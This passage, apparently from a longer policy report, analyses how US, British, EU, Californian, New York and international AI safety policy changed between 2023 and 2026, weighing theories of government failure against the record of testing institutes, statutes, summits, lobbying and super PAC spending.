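| Staff | Small | Small, with departures | Small; three senior officials to report to the White House |
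| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | One director dismissed within days in April 2026; the next resigned after a few months | Head of NIST, as acting director |
| Published evaluations | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Models from China's DeepSeek, among others; publication stopped by August 2026 | Still stopped in November 2026 |
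| Reporting line | NIST | NIST; two White House officials invited to help manage it from about April 2026 | NIST formally; a White House office informally |

Much of the recent detail comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published its findings. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

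The $10 million budget is very small for the job. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, it would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre's British counterpart receives about eight times as much.

The institute took on the job of opposing foreign regulation when it was renamed CAISI in June 2025, but it also continued testing. In November 2024 it had formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and others to test AI for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that CAISI kept the taskforce going and that more than ten agencies belonged to it by May 2026.

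The renaming of the centre in autumn 2026 seems to have changed nothing but the name. Its worst period was the preceding spring and summer, when it kept the same name but lost two directors, stopped publishing and became less able to inform the public.

Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" took no power away from anyone, but it has a practical drawback. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Trump's order covers official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so agencies must use almost the same term there for an ordinary chatbot. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Even a good definition could not change existing statutes, which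 refer to artificial intelligence.

### Did voters choose the reversal?

The January 2025 revocation matches the reversal prediction. A new party took power, and the only compulsory federal duty on frontier developers ended the same day. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had explicitly promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so the change may have been democracy working normally.

This reply greatly weakens the revocation as evidence. Suppose the theory behind the reversal prediction gave a 95% chance that Trump would revoke the order once elected. Given the written promise, the chance would have been perhaps 85% even if the theory were false. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so the revocation barely supports the theory.

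But few voters probably had AI reporting rules in mind. By September 2026, 73% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll makes it harder to defend the later decisions as the public's choice, although it was taken nearly two years after the election and cannot show what voters wanted at the time.

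The platform promised to repeal Order 14110, but it did not promise to leave the testing centre without a permanent director or to stop it from publishing. The mandate for repeal does not cover those decisions, so they are better evidence of government failure than the revocation. But they fit the reversal prediction less exactly, because they came more than a year after power changed hands.

Rivalry with China explains some of the record. Trump gave it as his reason for cancelling the signing in May 2026. But Biden faced the same rival and chose compulsory reporting, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the two presidents' policies differed.

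### Testing that the public cannot see

Defenders of the administration can also argue that only the centre's name changed and the testing continued. They have a good case for the first year under the new name, when the taskforce grew and CAISI published evaluations. By keeping its predecessor's testers at work, the administration stopped short of a full policy reversal, which counts against the strong form of the reversal prediction.

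The case is weaker from the summer of 2026, because tests whose results outsiders cannot read do nothing to correct unequal information, one of the market failures that justify a public testing body. Such tests can still help, for example by warning a company or an intelligence agency about a dangerous capability before release. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, even though Order 14409 does not name it.

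Secrecy also makes it harder to test the drift prediction, that public bodies will serve goals of their own. If CAISI had published findings that embarrassed its own government, they would have counted against the prediction. Its best-known evaluation, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones and were less secure. That may well be correct, but the administration wanted American companies to win and welcomed the finding. Since CAISI stopped publishing, it has had no chance to show its independence.

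### Drift at the centre or at the White House

Wolf's theory of government failure describes agencies that pursue bigger budgets and newer technology for their own sake. The testing centre does not fit this description. Its budget is still $10 million, it has lost staff, and it has given up the publications that brought it attention.

The White House's conduct fits the prediction better. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the new term was an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) celebrates the change as the start of an era. On the same day, the president compared the accord to a constitution. Renaming a technology and gathering famous executives attract far more attention, and sooner, than competent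 testing does.

The White House's closer control of the centre could also be a form of drift. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. The White House attributes the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to Reuters, an official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the people who make decisions on AI. Others argued that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

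If the White House wanted better testing, the centre should soon get a permanent director and a larger budget, and publish its unclassified findings again. If it mainly wanted control, the officials should stay close to the president while the other problems continue. The record up to early December 2026 slightly favours the second explanation, because the centre had lacked a permanent director for months and nothing had replaced its public reports, though the move was only about two months old.

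### The return toward oversight

The best reply to the charge of government failure is that the administration changed course when the danger became clearer. In May, before Trump signed Order 14409, Hardin (2026) wrote in *White House working group on AI*, for the Future of Life Institute, that a proposed White House group to oversee the testing of powerful models could be a significant pivot. The framework, the accord and the task force all followed Mythos within six months. They came under the same president who had revoked Biden's order, so this reversal was not the result of another change of party.

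A government that loosens its rules when a risk seems remote and tightens them when it seems near may simply be learning. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". He is right about the delay, since more than 16 months passed between the revocation and Order 14409, and during that time companies had no federal duty to report their most powerful models. But "redo" is less accurate, because the new order does not restore that duty or cover biological weapons.

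The reversal prediction is worded too broadly to be much use here. It counts changes due to "short-term interest" as well as changes of party, so a supporter could claim that both the loosening of 2025 and the partial tightening of 2026 confirm it. A fairer test is whether the tightening responded to the danger or to the election calendar.

The dates are consistent with both an electoral motive and a reaction to Mythos. The companies signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, when opposition to data centres was a problem for Republican candidates. But Order 14409 came five months before the vote and closely followed Mythos, and the timetable of 3 December came a month after the vote, when a purely electoral gesture would no longer have been useful. In Peltzman's model of regulation, politicians tighten rules when alarm gives voters more influence and relax them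 as attention fades. The 2026 measures fit the first half of that pattern, and so does their weakness, since the companies gave up very little.

From January 2027, the Congress elected in November will provide a test of whether the administration learned from the events of 2026 or acted mainly for the election. Trump's orders do not need Congress's approval, but Congress sets the testing centre's budget and could require the centre to publish its findings. It could also write the accord's audits into law, which would make them much harder for the next president to undo. If the administration acted mainly for the election, it should now let the deadlines of 31 December and 31 January slip without consequence. The case that it learned will be considerably stronger if it enforces them while voters are paying less attention, or supports a law that does.

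## Other governments as a comparison

The federal record alone is not enough to show why Washington undid Joe Biden's AI policy. A rival party had won the presidency, and the policy was an executive order that the new president could revoke with a signature. Governments of every kind may also tend to abandon safety policy. Looking at other governments helps separate these possible causes, because they did not always occur together there.

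If governments in general are the problem, safety policy should have collapsed elsewhere too, with or without an election. If the change of party caused the collapse, policy should have survived wherever the same people stayed in office. If legal form matters most, statutes should have outlasted orders and informal arrangements regardless of who won elections. Britain changed its governing party without having a statute in place, while the European Union had a statute and no clear change of control. California and New York passed statutes that a hostile federal government wanted to override, and the international summits had no legal force.

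### Britain kept its institute

The British institute is the closest match to the American one. Both date from November 2023, neither had a statutory basis, and a rival party later took power in both countries. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its plans in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). Labour won the election of July 2024 and renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

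The institute continued to study whether people can keep control of advanced AI, although its new name could have meant an end to that work. The trade association techUK (2025) described the institute's later research on human control, social disruption and the manipulation of opinion. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was studying abilities that could help a model evade control. According to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it was also helping to distribute up to £27 million for research on making AI follow human goals.

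The budget has grown since Sunak's government committed £100 million over two years, a sum that Chatham House, a London think tank, says is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. Labour allocated £240 million in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The spending review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, so the allocation works out at £60 million to £80 million a year, up from £50 million. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

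The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that by July 2026 the institute had more than 100 and had tested over 30 advanced models. Before the renaming, the institute released its testing software and published joint evaluations with its American counterpart. Afterwards it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, highlights the finding that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months.

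If a new party keeps its predecessor's safety policy in substance, that should count against the reversal prediction. Suppose the institute had a 50% chance of surviving intact if the theory behind the prediction is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.625, so someone who gave the theory a 50% chance beforehand should lower that to 38% if the institute survives intact.

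The institute went through a second upheaval in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, a new Labour prime minister, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which spans three generations of frontier models.

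Washington also moved its AI testers closer to the head of government in 2026, after they had stopped publishing their findings. Britain's testers continued to speak publicly. On 29 November the institute warned Prime Minister Burnham by letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this to a committee of MPs the next day, released the letter and credited Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Political control of a testing body therefore need not silence it. But the warning suited Burnham, who wanted to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, so it is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than a finding that embarrassed him would be.

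### Britain dropped its bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the aim but didn't say what the rules would contain, as Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* noted. When asked a year later whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

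Ministers' statements in autumn 2026 differed in how firmly they committed to legislation. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He also recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until it created factory inspectors in 1833. Britain already has inspectors for AI but still lacks a law for them to enforce.

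*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, makes roughly that complaint. The institute depends on companies' goodwill. It has no right to see a model before release or to be told of an incident, and nobody has the power to halt a release if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition.

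On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including openness about risks and checks by independent experts. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he hopes to secure them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that the United States and China develop nearly all frontier AI, so Britain could lose access to the technology if it passed such a law alone. He also said that no one country could pass such a law, according to Constantin (2026).

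The worry has some basis. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and has less power over American companies than California does, so the laws passed in those two places don't prove that Britain could safely pass one too. Yet the leading companies already let the institute test their models voluntarily. A law that only made this access compulsory would require little more of them, and they seem unlikely to give up British customers to avoid it.

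The missing bill is better evidence of government failure than Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Trump had promised the revocation before the election, so it may have been what voters wanted. Labour promised binding rules, won, and had not introduced them more than two years later, so a change of party cannot explain the broken promise. Chatham House attributes this to the government's focus on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment with America's. That would be a short-term interest of the kind the reversal prediction describes, though it could also be a sincere judgement about what the country needed.

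### The European Union delayed part of its law

The EU's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier companies build, followed on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are among the most powerful, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

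The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties in the first year, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

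The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed a different part of the law, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It was adopted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The omnibus also made the law stricter in some respects. It bans AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement.

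The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Chatham House instead cites industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and anxiety about growth. The EU postponed the rules for which standards were missing, but kept the deadlines for developers of general-purpose models, who already had a code of practice showing them how to comply. If pressure from the largest AI companies had been decisive, the EU would probably have postponed the duties on frontier models first.

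Late standards explain only some of the omnibus's changes. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine which systems count as high-risk. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding. These changes are permanent, and no technical standard would have made them unnecessary. The EU says experience showed that the old rules burdened small firms. That may be true, but a legislature under pressure from business would probably give the same explanation.

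Even on the official account, public bodies made a rule and then failed to prepare for it in time. That fits Wolf's theory of government failure, in which politicians get much more credit for passing a law than for making it work. The idea that reversals come from elections doesn't fit this case, because Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed to postpone part of it.

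### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
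| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
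| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test, so it singles out large developers at least as much. His objection therefore does not explain why he accepted SB 53, and the difference in burden is a better explanation. Under SB 1047, the first fine for a model that took $200 million of computing power to train could have reached $20 million, and the bill would have forbidden some releases altogether.

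Learning from experience may also have played a part. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, which is what SB 53 mainly provides. But New York also dropped a ban on releases that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and it did so without a similar review. Its legislature had passed the ban with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

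Both states enacted a law, and in both the governor removed or rejected the part that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. This is close to the compromise that Peltzman's model of regulation predicts. It only partly supports the capture prediction, because companies would have faced no new duties if they had gotten everything they wanted.

Neither law has been tested much. The RAISE Act has not taken effect. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that the state is willing to take a frontier company to court. But the reported allegation, that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, goes beyond SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own published framework but sets no standard for how good that framework must be.

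### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn.

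Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directing the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. In March 2026 the White House released a policy framework in which it asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) lists the framework alongside a bill, introduced at about the same time, that would instead protect the states' freedom to legislate.

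These attempts are the best evidence that legal form matters. Trump ended Biden's federal reporting duty within hours of taking office. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so he needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to end SB 53, which took effect on schedule three weeks after he signed the order against state AI laws. Even so, the threat of federal lawsuits and lost funds may have weakened later laws by giving governors a reason to sign modest ones. Hochul settled the final terms of the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order.

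### From safety to action to impact

The first international AI summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. None of the texts that governments signed there or at later summits is legally binding, so changes in their wording are the main evidence of how governments' priorities shifted.

| Summit | What governments or companies signed | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
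| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Companies' promise to publish safety frameworks; a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 16 companies; ten countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, with voluntary cooperation on security | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

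The summit texts came to cover more subjects and more countries, but had less to do with catastrophic risk. Chatham House criticises the United Nations for a process that requires everyone to agree and so produces only what the most reluctant members will accept. Similarly, at the summits it was easier to get 80 governments to praise the benefits of AI than to get them to accept a limit on it.

Each host also chose a theme that suited it. France used its summit to announce large investments in French data centres, and India wanted developing countries to have better access to AI. This mildly supports the drift prediction that public bodies will pursue prestige and other goals of their own. But a country with no frontier AI company may reasonably care more about access than about safety tests in California. Adding its concerns to the agenda is not a failure of government.

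A smaller group returned to safety in 2026. On 9 November, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Emmanuel Macron, who was behind the Paris Call, was also president when France hosted the "action" summit in 2025. Governments can therefore move back towards safety, as well as away from it, without an election.

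### How much legal form explains

The American cases fit the idea that statutes last and orders do not, but the other cases fit it less well. Britain's institute has no statutory basis, yet it survived a change of party and the abolition of its department. The EU's act is a statute that three institutions must agree to amend, yet they postponed much of it less than eight months after the Commission proposed the change.

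A statute protects a policy only as long as someone with the power to block repeal wants to keep it. In the United States, a president who wants to repeal a statute needs the agreement of both houses of Congress, and either may refuse. In the European Union, the Commission, the member states and most of the Parliament all wanted a delay, so the difficulty of changing the law hardly mattered. In Britain, a government with a majority in the Commons can repeal a statute fairly easily, and the institute survived because both main parties found it useful.

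The reversal prediction, that governments in general abandon safety policy when power changes hands, is too broad for these cases. They better fit the weaker claim that governments keep measures that place little burden on companies, such as voluntary testing and published frameworks, and drop, delay or never pass measures that could stop a product. Britain's bill and the bans on risky releases in California and New York are examples of the second kind. The EU's duties for frontier models are the main exception, because they are binding, carry large fines and took effect on time. How far they remain an exception depends on whether the Commission uses its new powers against a large American company.

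These cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not independent of one another. New York modelled its final law on California's. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement on 11 February 2025 and renamed its institute three days later, less than a month after Trump took office. If European and British ministers softened their policies partly to please Washington, one American election influenced several of the cases, and counting each as a separate test of how governments behave would exaggerate the evidence.

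No case yet shows what happens when a party hostile to a frontier AI statute wins control of the government that passed it. The closest upcoming case is California, where Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and the next governor will decide how vigorously the state applies SB 53.

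## Lobbying and campaign spending records

American companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying the federal government, and political committees must disclose most of what they raise and spend on elections. These records are relevant to the common-rules prediction (companies will ask for limits that apply to all of them) and the capture prediction (rules will follow the companies' wishes). AI companies could lobby for federal regulation under either prediction, so the rule a company wants matters more than the amount it spends.

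### Restraint or a barrier to rivals

To tell the two kinds of request apart, it helps to ask whether the rule would bind the company that wants it, exempt small rivals, or raise costs mainly for others.

Suppose a licence costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.05% of its revenue, and a company with revenue of $40 million would pay 25%. The large company would get a barrier against newcomers very cheaply. Suppose instead that the rule is a 75-day wait before releasing any new frontier model, and that the large company's model would have earned $10 million a day. The wait could cost that company $750 million and would cost the small one nothing. If the large company asks for the licence, that fits the capture prediction; if it asks for the wait, that fits the common-rules prediction.

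Some companies ask for a single national law weaker than the state laws it would replace. Such a law would bind every company equally but restrain none more than before, so the request is not evidence for the common-rules prediction. The government's agreement to it would support the capture prediction.

### Federal lobbying

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.26 million | $0.28 million |
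| 2024 | $1.76 million | $0.72 million |
| First half of 2025 | Just over $1.1 million | About $1.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from PowerMap (2026), a website that compiles lobbying data, and are less reliable than those for 2026, which come from Golem, a German technology site. The 2025 figures are approximate and are based on Golem's report that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in a year and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. At that pace, Anthropic was spending about 25 times as much a year as in 2023, and OpenAI about 17 times as much.

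Older technology companies spend far more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $4.1 million, according to Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies. A year earlier, Meta spent $8 million in a single quarter (Axios, 2025). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was still the largest spender among the older companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million. But Meta also lobbies on children's safety, digital trade and misinformation, and companies do not have to divide their totals by subject. Anthropic and OpenAI lobby mostly on AI, so comparing totals exaggerates how much more Meta spends on AI policy.

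Totals from different trackers are also hard to combine. The Project On Government Oversight's (POGO's) *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* give a second-quarter total of only $4.4 million for the same companies. POGO evidently counts more kinds of payment, so its growth rate is more useful here than its totals.

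Rapid growth in lobbying is only weak evidence for one theory over the other, because any company with fast-growing revenue would probably lobby more, especially with at least 99 AI bills before Congress. Disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. Anthropic, which wants stricter federal rules, spent more on lobbying in early 2026 than OpenAI did, although an advocate of stricter rules told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

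### Two campaign networks

Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them dominated the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future began in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, was formed a few months later to oppose it.

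| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit |
| Raised by its committees | $80.8 million | $9.2 million by July 2026 |
| Spent on federal races | $37.3 million | $20.8 million by July 2026 |
| Primaries | 25 of the first 26 candidates it backed won | Its candidates won in every race but one of 11 |
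| Largest loss | South Carolina Senate race | New York's 12th District primary |

The totals come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Networks*, part of a tracker that uses official election filings. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and the Brockmans supplied about 93% of the money that Leading the Future's committees disclosed. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Andreessen warned in 2023 that large AI companies would capture their regulators, and two years later he was helping to fund one of the industry's largest attempts to influence its own rules.

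The network claimed in April 2026 to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference could be pledges, or money given to its affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Public First's committees seem to have spent more than they raised, probably because they must report large campaign expenditures within days but donations less often.

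Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in late July (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent vast sums (WYSU 2026). It barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This restriction matters less if the nonprofit can then spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to Public First.

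### What the campaign money bought

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) puts total support from pro-safety committees at $19 million.

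Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". According to an account republished by Encode AI, Brad Carson of Public First called the result a "tactical defeat". Carson, who had an interest in finding some success, also claimed that his network's pressure had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

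Leading the Future's win rate in primaries overstates its effect on the results. Of the first 26 candidates it backed who had faced a primary, 25 won, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But a committee could expect the same record without changing any result if it backed 26 candidates who each had a 96% chance of winning. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, got most of its wins from candidates who were already favoured. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

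By late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general-election races, according to Sledge. The largest expenditure was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary backing a Republican who lost in November.

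AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two main networks' advertisements largely avoided AI. Even a victory is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation. The same day's ballot measures are better evidence, because voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of the 41. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

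These results count modestly against the capture prediction. Part of the industry spent money but failed to elect a Congress that would obviously favour weak rules, and another part spent heavily on the opposite side. The prediction works best when an industry is united and voters pay no attention, and neither was true in 2026. But a network can gain influence without winning many contested seats. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and just over $20 million after the election. A member of Congress who fears a costly primary in 2028 may vote differently to avoid it.

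### The signing that Trump cancelled

The best-documented case of industry influence on a federal text in 2026 did not depend on campaign money. Donald Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May but cancelled hours before the ceremony, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the cancellation followed calls to the president from technology industry leaders and David Sacks, an investor and former AI czar who still advised the White House from outside.

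Negotiations continued for 12 days. White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed the order on 1 June, and Trump signed it the next day. A source told Axios that Sacks had obtained a shorter period of government access to new models and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*). Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had also pushed for the clause ruling out compulsory licences.

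BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the May draft with the signed text and found two notable differences.

| Term | May draft | Signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Longest government access before trusted partners get a model | 90 days | 30 days |
| Agencies' route for consulting NIST, the standards agency | Directly to its director | Through the commerce secretary |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
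| Who sets the standard for covered models | The government | The government |

If BGR is right that there were only two notable differences, the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. In that case, Sacks may have won those points, but only before 21 May, and the cancellation achieved much less than it seemed to. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day limit and did not get it either.

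Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the signed order "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but ultimately lost, because Trump signed practically the same document. Companies that feared a voluntary system would later become compulsory still had the same reason to fear it. Axios, however, said the cancelled version had "stricter requirements". Its longer access period justifies that description, but the practical effect was limited because no company had to grant access.

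The episode is good evidence that a few people with access to the president could stop a signing at the last moment, but weaker evidence that they controlled the policy. Trump had his own doubts about the order, according to Axios, and companies would have faced almost the same rules if he had signed it on 21 May. Peltzman's model of political compromise fits this outcome better than the strong form of capture theory does.

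### The proposals of autumn 2026

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and rival company leaders Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

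In November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law for frontier companies but opposing a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". That charge is easier to assess separately for each duty the law would impose.

| Proposed duty | Likely cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Compulsory risk assessments | Low, because it already publishes Risk Reports |
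| Outside testing, with evaluators inside the company | Low, because METR staff already work there |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | High; its own voluntary wait is 14 days |
| Government power to block risky training | Potentially very high, especially for a company in the lead |

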